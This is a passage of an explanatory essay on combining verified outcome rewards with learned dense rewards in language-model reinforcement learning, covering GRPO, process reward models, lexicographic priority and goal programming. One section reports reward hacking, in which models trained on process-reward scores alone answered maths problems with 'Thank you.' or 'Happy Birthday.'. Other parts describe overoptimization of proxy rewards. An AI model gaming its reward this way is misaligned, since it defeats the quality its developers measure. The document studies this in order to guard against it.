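# Should Verified Outcome Rewards Take Strict Priority over Learned Dense Rewards?

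## Verified outcomes, learned scores and the ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, a reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The rule that maps situations to actions is the policy. Rewards often come after many actions, and Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, counts such delayed consequences among the basic conditions of the field. In a language model, the actions are tokens (words or pieces of words, written one after another) and the model is the policy. A whole response to a prompt is one attempt. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, define the aim of training as maximizing the expected reward over such attempts, often with a penalty when the model drifts far from a fixed reference copy.

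Developers can get that reward from a check of the finished answer, which is mostly trustworthy but carries little information, or from a second trained model's score, which carries much more information but can mislead. How to combine the two is an open problem in training models for mathematics and programming.

### The check and the score

A verified outcome reward comes from checking the final result against a ground truth, and it is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The program or procedure that checks the result is called the verifier. Examples are an answer matcher in mathematics, a unit test in programming and a proof checker for formal proofs. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this approach. It uses the older recipe for training on human preferences but replaces the learned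 reward model with a verification function.

A school algebra problem shows the limits of such a check. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. If the numerator is x, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, which gives 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14. A maths verifier checks only the final answer. It parses the answer into symbolic form, simplifies it and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference, as *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes. So 14 earns 1, even if it was a lucky guess, while an attempt that sets up the equation correctly but slips to 5x = 6x − 7 ends at 7 and earns 0, the same as a nonsensical answer.

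People call this signal sparse because it gives so many different attempts the same number that it is rarely informative. A dense signal differs between most attempts, or between most steps of one attempt.

Dense signals usually come from a learned proxy reward, which is a trained model's score that stands in for the quality developers want. The simpler kind is an outcome-level reward model, which gives a whole response one score. Developers train it on solutions marked right or wrong, or on pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other. Despite the model's name, its score is an estimate of correctness, not a verified outcome. The model usually doesn't compare the response with a reference answer, so developers can use it on problems that have none, but its estimate may be wrong.

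A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Lightman and colleagues had people mark every step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, then trained a model to predict the labels. The dataset had 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. On the failed attempt above, a good PRM would score the set-up highly and drop at the line 5x = 6x − 7, and that drop is what makes the scores useful for teaching. To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities. Five steps at 0.9 each come to about 0.59, so this method puts longer solutions at a disadvantage.

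The extra detail can save a lot of training. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that runs with PRM scores matched the accuracy of a verifier-only run on a standard set of maths problems in about 30% of the training steps. This worked only when a solution's worst step determined its value. When the step scores were added up in the ordinary way, training collapsed almost at once.

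Liu and colleagues note that researchers often call learned reward models "verifiers" too, which blurs the most important distinction, between learned scores and verified outcomes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that a process reward model (PRM) predicts whether a step is good, whereas a programmatic check establishes it. That work also applies programmatic checks to individual steps, so a dense signal need not be learned. In most language-model training, though, the reliable signal is sparse, and developers who want a dense signal have to accept a learned score.

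### What goes wrong with a learned score

Proxy exploitation, more often called reward hacking, occurs when training raises a reward while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Cheng and colleagues trained maths models on PRM scores alone and logged the verified reward without using it. At around step 270, the verified reward fell sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising. The model had begun answering maths problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. Their PRM scored each step using only the text up to that point, so a lone pleasantry could earn a high score. Training stayed stable when they added a verified reward for a tenth of the problems.

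### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

A reward does nothing until an algorithm converts it into a change in the model. For language models that algorithm is very often group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the current model writes a group of G answers. Each answer i receives a reward $r_i$. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

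$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the advantage, a measure of how much better an answer did than its baseline, which here is the rest of its group. A positive advantage makes every token of that answer more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. All tokens of an answer share the same value, so a brilliant step in a failed solution goes down with the rest. (*DeepSeekMath* also has a version that normalizes step scores and gives each token the sum of the scores still to come. Its experiments scored answers with learned reward models; the now familiar pairing of GRPO with a verifier came later.)

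When all the answers in a group receive the same verifier result, the model learns nothing from that group, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, this holds however many of the answers were wrong. Such ties are common on hard problems. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters, before training, failed every sampled attempt on 45.6% of the prompts in one maths collection and on 82.9% in a harder one.

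### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a model writes four answers to one prompt, A, B, C and D, and only A and B are correct. A learned reward model scores them 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. It rates B fairly high, but it badly underrates A and gives the highest score to C, which is wrong.

| Answer | Verifier only | Proxy only | Sum, proxy weight 0.5 | Sum, proxy weight 2 | Lexicographic place |
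|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 2nd |
| B (correct) | 1 | 0.7 | 1.35 | 2.40 | 1st |
| C (wrong) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.80 | 3rd |
| D (wrong) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4th |
| Order | A = B, then C = D | C, B, A, D | B, A, C, D | B, C, A, D | B, A, C, D |

With the verifier alone, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO gives A and B an advantage of +1 each and C and D −1 each. This is safe, but it discards whatever the proxy got right about B. With the proxy alone, the advantages are about −0.82 for A, +0.67 for B, +1.27 for C and −1.12 for D. Training then pushes hardest towards C, a wrong answer, and discourages A, a correct one.

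A weighted sum multiplies each signal by a fixed weight and adds the results. If the verifier's weight is 1 and the proxy's weight is w, A receives 1 + 0.2w and C receives 0.9w, so C overtakes A once w exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43. C overtakes B only once w exceeds 5. Designers do not know the scores in advance, so they need a bound that holds for any group. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a correct answer receives at least 1 and a wrong answer receives at most w, so any proxy weight below 1 keeps every correct answer above every wrong one.

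Published rewards differ in whether correctness outweighs all the other parts combined. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) lists a reward for school maths problems in which a correct answer is worth 2.0 and the other parts (tags, format, the presence of a number) are worth 1.7 together, so a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one. In its reward for code, passing all tests is worth 1.0 and the other parts add up to 2.1. A program that passes its tests must also parse, so it scores at least 1.5, but a failing program that earns all the other parts can still outscore it. The other parts in both rewards are hand-written rules rather than learned scores, but the arithmetic is the same.

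Lexicographic priority, also called strict priority, uses the second signal only to break ties on the first, just as a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words that share the first. B ranks above A because both are correct and B has the higher proxy score, and C ranks above D because both are wrong and C has the higher score. No proxy score could raise C above A, because A is correct and C is wrong. GRPO needs numerical rewards, not just a ranking, so Tao and colleagues rescale the proxy scores into a narrow band around 1 for correct answers and another around 0 for wrong ones. If each band extended 0.1 to either side, A, B, C and D would receive 0.9, 1.1, 0.1 and −0.1.

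Within a single group of answers, then, strict priority and a sum with a small proxy weight give the same order. They can rank whole policies differently, because a policy's results are averages. If one policy gets 80% of answers correct with a mean proxy score of 0.50, and another gets 79% correct with a mean of 0.60, strict priority picks the first. A sum with a proxy weight of 0.5 picks the second, by 1.09 to 1.05, even though that weight never puts a wrong answer above a correct one. The order of answers also does not determine how strongly each one affects the model's update, because GRPO rescales the rewards before using them.

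Slack is the loss on the first objective that a designer accepts so that the second can affect the choice. With a slack of two percentage points, the lexicographic rule would also pick the 79% policy.

A gate counts the learned score only when the verifier gives a specified result. Agrawal and colleagues count it only when every answer in the group has failed, so their method uses the verifier alone on these four answers. Liu and colleagues describe a method for code that counts the learned score only for answers that pass. This would rank B above A and leave C and D tied.

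In a staged combination, the weight of a signal changes during training. For example, a proxy weight might start at 2, which ranks C ahead of A, and fall to zero by the end.

### The question and four answers to it

Agrawal and colleagues come close to endorsing strict priority for the verified outcome, under which no gain in the learned reward, however large, can make up for a lost correct answer. They argue that process reward models (PRMs) have biases and blind spots, and that combining the two rewards carelessly lets an imperfect signal override a reliable one.

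Defenders of the weighted sum favor it because it sets a rate of exchange between the two rewards. Someone willing to give up one correct answer in a hundred for much better work on the other ninety-nine would reject strict priority, which forbids that trade. Planners have long faced the same choice between weights and priority levels in goal programming, a branch of optimization for meeting several targets at once.

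Others would use the learned reward only as an aid to learning. It helps most while the model can solve almost nothing, and developers can then withdraw it. Alternatively, they can build it from the start as potential-based shaping, a form of added reward that leaves the best policies unchanged. On this view, the ranking of the two signals matters less than ensuring that the learned reward doesn't affect which policy training finally produces.

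The remaining view is that the verifier is not reliable enough to trust. Tao and colleagues found that answer matchers reject many correct answers written in an unexpected format. Lightman and colleagues, who graded solutions by their final answers, warn that this also passes solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. If such errors are common enough, answer A, which passed the check but had a proxy score of only 0.2, may be a lucky guess, and answer C, which failed the check but scored 0.9, may be right.

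## The case for putting the verified outcome strictly first

People who put the verified outcome strictly first hold that a high proxy score should never compensate for a wrong result. They trust the outcome because, as Agrawal and colleagues state, it is hard to hack as long as the verifier is trustworthy. When a higher proxy score raises a weighted sum, nobody can tell from the total whether the gain was real. Under strict priority, a faulty proxy can misorder only options that tie on the verified outcome.

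The case for strict priority depends partly on the premise that learned rewards go wrong in training often enough to matter, and there is good evidence for that. It also depends on the premise that designers should never accept less correctness in exchange for a higher learned reward, which is much harder to defend.

### What optimization does to a learned reward

Human judgments are expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy, both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They recorded the gold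 model's scores as optimization proceeded.

With both methods the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the original one:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

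Here α reflects the early gain and β sets how fast it erodes, and each method has its own values. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The gain is gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

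Larger proxy reward models and more labels both improved the gold scores. A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, acted like early stopping, in that the model followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence but moved less far along it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The drop in the gold score matters more than the gap between it and the proxy score. Suppose a proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Picking answers with high proxy scores would still raise the true reward on average, though by less than the proxy score. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, each extra proxy point brings half a point of true reward on average. Since the gold score fell, the proxies' errors can't all have been of this kind. There is therefore no fixed exchange rate between proxy points and quality.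 Gaining a proxy point goes with higher quality at the start of training, no change at the peak, and lower quality afterwards.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

More preference data helps less than one might hope. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved a ceiling on the true reward Δ that any policy can gain from M comparisons while staying within a KL divergence of K:

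$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof treats the rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution. Because of the logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data ceiling by only a little under 40% (with p set to 1), and doubling the ceiling requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power. Once K passes about log(pM), moving further from the original model adds nothing to the ceiling and risks over-optimization. Aouad and colleagues tested their scaling law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted the results with an R² between 97% and 99%.

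A verifier isn't subject to this ceiling, because it supplies new information about every answer it checks throughout training. Neither team tested this contrast, since both used a learned model as the gold standard. Their results directly support limiting how far a proxy is optimized, but a designer could do that by stopping early, and strict priority is a stronger requirement.

### Giving up continuity

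Expected utility theory sets out when a person's preferences among gambles amount to maximizing the average of a single number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 version has four axioms. Completeness means that the person can compare any two gambles. Transitivity means that if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change which is better. Strict priority breaks the fourth axiom, continuity, which requires that if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

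Suppose a designer can have either a clumsy correct proof for certain or a gamble that yields an elegant correct proof with probability α and a wrong proof otherwise. The gamble is better at α = 1 and worse at α = 0. Continuity requires some α in between, perhaps 99% or 99.9999%, at which the two options are equally good. Under strict priority, the gamble is worse at every α below 1 and better at α = 1, so no such α exists.

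Someone who rejects continuity must think the wrong proof is infinitely worse than the clumsy one, not just worthless. If the three proofs are worth 2, 1 and 0, the wrong proof is worthless but continuity still holds, with the balancing point at α = 1/2.

Hausner (1954) worked out what follows without the continuity axiom. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) presents the result, anyone whose preferences satisfy the other three axioms still maximizes expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers compared in order of priority (lexicographically). If correctness comes first and the proxy score second, adding any multiple of correctness to the proxy's entry leaves the ranking unchanged, because that entry matters only when correctness ties, but adding the proxy score to the correctness entry can change the ranking.

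Reinforcement learning needs this for sequences of events, and Shakerinava and colleagues supplied it. Their extra axiom, memorylessness, requires that past events not alter how one ranks possible futures, except that some events end the matter altogether. The utility of an event e followed by a future τ is then

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\,u(\tau)$$

where r(e) is a list of rewards and the matrix Γ(e) plays the part of the usual discount factor. Its entries above the diagonal are zero, so a low-priority reward never leaks into a higher one.

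They also show that two numbers are enough when one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it. If a wrong answer is that outcome, it has utility (−1, 0), and a correct answer of quality s has utility (0, s). Policies then rank first by accuracy and, if accuracy ties, by the average quality of their correct answers. This version treats all wrong answers as equally bad, so answers C and D in the earlier example would tie, and ranking them by proxy score requires a further assumption.

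Designers could instead set a hard constraint, such as "maximize quality with accuracy of at least 80%", but they would have to choose the threshold without knowing what accuracy is attainable. The best policy under a constraint may also have to act at random or depend on where the task starts. Shakerinava and colleagues proved that a lexicographic problem with finitely many states and actions and suitable discounting has a single deterministic policy that is best from every starting point.

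This shows that strict priority is coherent, but for most work a training designer probably has no reason to reject continuity. A designer who rejected it would have to turn down a change that made every correct solution far clearer if it also caused one extra wrong answer in a billion. Anyone who ends a run to save compute while accuracy is still rising slowly has already traded some correctness for compute. Shakerinava and colleagues limit lexicographic objectives to cases where the goals cannot be traded off, which they say may be less common in practice. They suggest using them for safety guardrails, such as keeping an AI system inside a sandbox.

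A better defence is that nobody knows what a point of a proxy score is worth, so a designer who would trade a little correctness for clarity may still refuse to trade it for the score. Gao and colleagues could tell when optimising the proxy stopped improving the gold score only because they had a gold model. For a designer without one, refusing every trade is crude but safe. It also discards whatever the proxy got right early on, so this defence supports strict priority only as a sensible default.

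### How lexicographic reinforcement learning works

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári studied lexicographic reinforcement learning in 1998. Their algorithm is a special case of one by Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Both build on Q-learning, which estimates for each state s and action a the total future reward Q(s, a) that will follow. The lexicographic version keeps a separate estimate for each reward, say $Q_1$ for the verified outcome and $Q_2$ for the proxy, and chooses an action as follows:

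1. Start with every available action.
2. Keep only the actions whose $Q_1$ is within a tolerance τ of the best $Q_1$.
3. Among those, keep only the actions whose $Q_2$ is within τ of the best remaining $Q_2$.
4. Pick one of the survivors at random. (During training, the agent also tries a random action now and then.)

Suppose three actions have estimated chances of leading to a correct result of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.60, and expected proxy scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0. With τ = 0, step 2 keeps only the first action, so the proxy has no effect. With τ = 0.02, step 2 keeps the first two, and the second is chosen because its proxy score is higher. The third action has the highest proxy score, but step 2 removes it in both cases.

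The same restriction applies when the algorithm updates its estimates. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best available action next. Lexicographic Q-learning uses the highest $Q_2$ among only the actions that pass the test on $Q_1$. Otherwise $Q_2$ would include proxy reward that the agent could collect only by giving up correctness.

Gábor and colleagues' algorithm allows no slack (τ = 0), while Wray and colleagues (2015) allowed some. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, Wray's group proved that a lexicographic planning algorithm converges, assuming each objective tolerates some loss.

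Skalse and colleagues proved that their learning algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions. States and actions must be finite, and rewards must be bounded. Future rewards must be discounted, or every attempt must end. Learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace while the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Finally, τ must be above zero but below the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions. Taken literally, this last condition rules out exact ties, and without ties the proxy would never matter, so the gap is best read as the smallest one between actions that aren't tied. Skalse and colleagues concede that a designer generally can't know this gap in advance.

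For any other τ, the guarantee is weaker. In the long run the policy loses at most τ/(1 − γ) on the top-priority reward, where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 1, which is the most a pass-or-fail reward can lose, so the guarantee is empty. The slack τ applies to every decision, so small losses can add up over a long attempt, and a language model may make thousands of token choices in one answer.

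Language models usually learn by policy gradient, which adjusts the model's parameters θ directly, and Skalse and colleagues have a version for that too. Let $K_1(\theta)$ be performance on the verified reward, $K_2(\theta)$ performance on the proxy and $k_1$ the level that $K_1$ has reached. The task is to maximize $K_2$ while keeping $K_1$ at or above $k_1 - \tau$. Their algorithm looks for a balance point of the Lagrangian

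$$L(\theta, \lambda) = K_2(\theta) + \lambda\,(K_1(\theta) - k_1 + \tau)$$

in which λ acts as a price on lost correctness. Whenever $K_1$ drops below the permitted level, λ rises and the updates shift back towards correctness. When $K_1$ is comfortably above it, λ falls, though never below zero. The updates for $K_1$ run on a faster timescale, so correctness settles first. At any one step this is just a weighted sum, but with weights that keep moving. The method inherits the guarantee of the algorithm underneath, so if that finds only a local optimum for a single reward, the result is a local lexicographic optimum.

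The experiments used small simulated tasks in which the agent had to minimize a safety cost first and maximize reward second. In a cart-balancing task, the Q-learning version matched the reward of unconstrained agents while staying fairly safe. On a grid with unsafe squares, it was the safest method but earned no reward. On the same grid, the two policy-gradient versions were about as safe as two of the three rival methods for constrained problems and earned more reward than either.

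The last task, driving through a busy junction, is the most relevant to hard prompts. No method reduced collisions below the level of a random driver, yet the lexicographic agents still learned to collect more reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully. The failure could be much less graceful if the second objective were a learned proxy, because the proxy would control training wherever the model can't yet improve the verified result.

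### Why the proxy may never count without slack

A verifier very often gives two answers the same result, but two estimates of how often an action or a policy leads to success are almost never equal. Suppose two policies both solve exactly 80% of problems, and a designer tests each on a different set of 1,000 prompts. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and the two policies will get the same number of correct answers only about 2% of the time. If a neural network predicts the success rates as decimals instead, the chance of a match is practically zero.

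With τ = 0, sampling noise determines which of two truly tied options is selected, and the proxy has no effect. A slack of two or three points would let the proxy break the tie between those two policies, but it would also allow a real loss of that size. For designers who reason about values or whole policies, strict priority without slack is almost the same as training on the verified outcome alone, so it matters a good deal whether outcome-only training works.

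### Can the outcome be enough on its own?

One worry is that a single number at the end of a long attempt holds too little information. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that this costs less than most researchers had assumed. Starting from recorded attempts with only a total reward each, they fit a function that assigns a reward to every step, choosing it so that the steps add up to the totals as closely as possible. Any algorithm that expects step rewards can then use it. With high probability, the resulting estimate of a policy's value is off by no more than a constant times

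$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

for N attempts of H steps each. The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains the candidate reward functions, including the true one, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some state and how often the recorded attempts do. Training on true step rewards depends on the same C, so outcome supervision is harder by at most a polynomial factor in H.

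Earlier reasoning compared the frequencies of whole attempts, which can make C exponentially larger. But in a language model, the state is all the text written so far, so the last state and action together are the whole attempt, and the two versions of C are the same. The comparison with step rewards still holds, but both kinds of training may need enormous amounts of data. A polynomial factor isn't always small either. Doubling the number of steps takes eight times as many attempts to keep this bound the same. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms and not from a shortage of information.

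*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) shows that GRPO can credit parts of an answer differently, even though it gives every token of the answer the same advantage. In the paper's example, six answers have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth begin with the same three tokens. The updates from those three answers add up on the shared opening. The result is the same as if a process reward model had scored the opening 0.33, the average reward of the three answers. That score is below the group average of 0.42, so the opening gets a negative advantage, −0.22. The proof assumes a loss that weights all tokens equally and one update per batch.

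Shared openings are common. When Sullivan and Koller trained a small model on maths problems using groups of six answers, all but 12 of 6,700 groups contained at least two answers with a shared opening. That figure makes the method look slightly better than it is, because two answers count as sharing an opening even if only their first word matches. The overlap grew as training went on.

They also found that the more answers share an opening, the more strongly GRPO encourages or discourages it, even if that means discouraging the first steps of the best answer in the group, as in the example. Correcting this by dividing each token's contribution by the number of answers that share it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average over five maths and reasoning benchmarks from 48.4% to 55.8% without a KL penalty, and from 53.9% to 57.4% with one. A small Llama model improved in one setting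 and got very slightly worse in the other. The correction used no learned process reward, so standard GRPO had been leaving some of the verifier's information unused.

### The objection from hard prompts

None of this helps when a model fails every attempt at a prompt, because that group of attempts provides no training signal, even about the openings they share. Jia and colleagues' bound doesn't help either, because it assumes recorded attempts that cover what a good policy would do. The lost signal on hard prompts is the main objection to outcome-only training and the main reason designers use a dense reward.

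Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, reply that most researchers have simply sampled too few attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p, a group of n independent attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

$$P(p, n) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

When each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.05, a group of 8 gives a usable signal 34% of the time and a group of 32 gives one 81% of the time. Small groups also make the signal erratic. A lone success among n attempts gets an advantage of $\sqrt{n-1}$, while each failure gets $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$, so one lucky attempt dominates the update.

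One test of this approach used AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model writes and runs code over dozens of turns to operate everyday apps. A 14-billion-parameter model was trained on just 90 tasks, with 32 attempts per task and a reward only for attempts that passed every test. Its success rate on the standard test set rose from 32.4% to 83.2%. Within about ten training steps, there were no longer any tasks on which all 32 attempts failed. After that, the hardest tasks stayed informative longest, and leaving them out lowered the success rate by 6 points. Nearly the same training method raised another model's score from 31.3% to 47.9% on a benchmark of real software repairs.

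Replacing the all-or-nothing reward with the fraction of tests passed lowered the AppWorld score by 1.8 points. Pu and colleagues treat that gap as only suggestive because they trained each variant once. It suggests that partial credit is unnecessary when groups are large. But the fraction of tests passed is a computed result, not a learned proxy, so the comparison doesn't show what a good process reward model would have added. Cutting the group size to 8 lowered the score by 16.4 points, but that run also used a quarter as many attempts, and Pu and colleagues didn't run a version with equal compute. They call that missing run the most important open check on their central claim.

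Large groups also take a lot of compute, and the amount needed rises quickly as success gets rarer. The main AppWorld run took 259,200 attempts and about 2,690 GPU-hours, starting from a model that could already solve a fair share of the tasks. If a model solves a task once in a thousand attempts, a group needs about 1,600 attempts to have an 80% chance of providing a usable signal, and if the model never solves the task, a group of any size will fail to provide one.

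Partial credit can slow learning when correct answers are rare. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied a simplified model of training in which an answer's score (its logit) rises at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage. Suppose a fully correct answer earns 1 and has a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has a probability of 0.1, and everything else earns −1. The advantages are similar, at about 1.8 and 1.6, but the mediocre answer's score grows 89 times as fast. The model comes to give the mediocre answer almost every time, which leaves little variation to learn from. Shang and colleagues proved that the delay grows without limit as the correct answer becomes rarer at the start. The guarantee is weaker in relative terms, because the proved ratio between training times with and without partial credit grows only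 as the thirteenth root of that rarity.

Shang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with GRPO to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving a reward of 0.5 for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both reward schemes tended to work. They also report cases in which partial credit worked and all-or-nothing reward failed, so the results don't show that partial credit is worse in general.

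The result is a problem for the full form of strict priority, in which a proxy ranks the failed answers. In the simplified model, the mediocre answer always gets a lower reward than the correct one, but learning still stalls because an answer's effect on training depends on its current probability as well as its rank.

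## The case for a weighted sum, and what goal programming shows

Strict priority only ranks the possible results, while a weighted sum also sets how much better one result is than another. Defenders of the weighted sum think designers can't avoid deciding this. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and clarity, scored from 0 to 1, has a weight of 0.1. A change that loses one correct answer in a thousand is then worth making if it raises average clarity by more than 0.01.

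A sum is also convenient because most reinforcement learning algorithms need one number per attempt or per step, and a sum provides it without separate value estimates or a tolerance. Even the policy-gradient method that Skalse and colleagues built for strict priority reduces to a weighted sum at any single step.

One argument for a weighted sum is that it can imitate strict priority if the designer gives the verified outcome a large enough weight. If this always worked, strict priority would be one setting of the weights and would need no special algorithms. Planners in operations research studied whether it does always work decades before anyone trained a language model.

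### Goal programming

Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson first used goal programming in 1955, to set executive pay, and Charnes and Cooper named it in 1961. It extends linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a linear function under linear constraints. Each goal has a target, and the program minimizes unwanted deviations from the targets. The weighted form multiplies each deviation by a penalty and adds the results. The preemptive form, which Ijiri developed in the 1960s, sorts the goals into priority levels and uses a lower level only to choose among plans that tie on all the levels above it.

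Suppose a workshop makes $20 of profit per hour of labour. Its owner wants to use at most 40 hours of labour a week and make at least $1,000 of profit. Forty hours yield only $800, and $1,000 takes 50 hours, so the goals conflict.

The weighted form adds 1 penalty point for each missing dollar of profit and w points for each hour above 40. Each extra hour between 40 and 50 adds w points and removes 20, so the best plan is 50 hours if w is below 20 and 40 hours if w is above 20. In the preemptive form with labour first, every plan of 40 hours or fewer meets the labour goal, and of those plans, 40 hours comes closest to the profit goal. So any w above 20 gives the same plan as strict priority for labour.

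A textbook supplement from McGraw-Hill (2021) works through a larger case. A company's original weighted plan would have required 833 new employees, an increase of more than 20%. Management then gave first priority to avoiding any growth in the workforce and keeping capital investment to $55 million or less. A long-run profit of $125 million and no cut in the workforce became second-priority goals. The supplement solves for one priority level at a time. Many plans meet both first-priority goals, and the one that comes closest to the second-priority goals keeps the workforce at its current size, invests exactly $55 million and misses the profit target by $8.75 million.

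The supplement then gets the same plan from a single linear program by multiplying the first-priority penalties by M, "a huge positive number". M doesn't have to be huge here. The penalty is 5 points for each missing million dollars of profit, 2M for each hundred extra workers, and 3M for each extra million dollars of capital. Starting from the preemptive plan, a hundred more workers would allow $1.05 million more profit, removing 5.25 penalty points. Another million dollars of capital would allow $1.35 million more profit, removing 6.75 points. Once M exceeds 2.625, either change would add more penalty than it removes. Setting M = 1 gives the original plan, with its 833 new employees.

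### When a finite weight is enough

Sherali (1982), in *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs*, studied how to characterize and compute weights that turn a priority order into a single objective. The reason such weights exist in linear programming is geometric. The permitted plans (if they are bounded) form a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and a linear objective always reaches its best value at a corner. Let g be the gap between the best value of the top-priority objective at any corner and the next best value. Let R be the range of the lower-priority objective over the corners. With a weight of M on the top objective, leaving its best value costs at least Mg and gains at most R. So any weight

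$$M > \frac{R}{g}$$

gives the same result as strict priority. The argument also covers integer programs with finitely many permitted plans. If the top objective takes only whole-number values, g is at least 1 and any M above R will do. With more than two levels, each weight has to outweigh everything below it.

A reinforcement learning problem with finitely many states and actions is a linear program too, if one describes a policy by how often it takes each action. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted by γ. These frequencies must satisfy

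$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a), \qquad x(s,a)\ge 0$$

where μ gives the chance of starting in each state and P gives the chance of moving from one state to another. In words, the visits to a state are the times the process starts there plus the times it arrives from somewhere else. The policy's total reward is the sum of r(s, a)x(s, a), which is linear in x, and the corners correspond to policies that never act at random. There are finitely many of those, so a large enough finite weight on the verified reward always produces a lexicographic optimum. Here g is the gap between the best verified return of any such policy and the next best, and R is the range of the proxy's returns.

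This is consistent with the earlier result that strict priority violates continuity. No single weight reproduces strict priority for every possible gamble, but a fixed problem offers a limited set of options, and the designer can choose a weight that does so for those. In the earlier choice between a certain clumsy proof and an elegant one that is correct with probability α, let elegance be worth 1 point. The weighted sum favors the certain proof if M exceeds α/(1 − α). This threshold is 999 when α is 99.9% and about a million when α is 99.9999%.

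The weight M therefore depends on a gap that the designer rarely knows. In the earlier example, the three actions had success chances of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.60 and expected proxy scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 1.0. The general bound requires M to exceed 0.7/0.01 = 70, although any M above 60 ranks the most reliable action first. If the second action's chance of success were 0.7999, M would have to exceed 6,000. Skalse and colleagues' guarantee for lexicographic learning has the same weakness.

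For a single answer, the gap between a pass and a fail is exactly 1, so a proxy weight below 1 is small enough to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one. If a model could choose its answer to each prompt independently, that weight would also produce the best policy under strict priority, which gives the correct answer with the highest proxy score on every prompt. But the same parameters determine the answers to all prompts, so a gain on one prompt may cause a loss on another.

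### Where the equivalence fails

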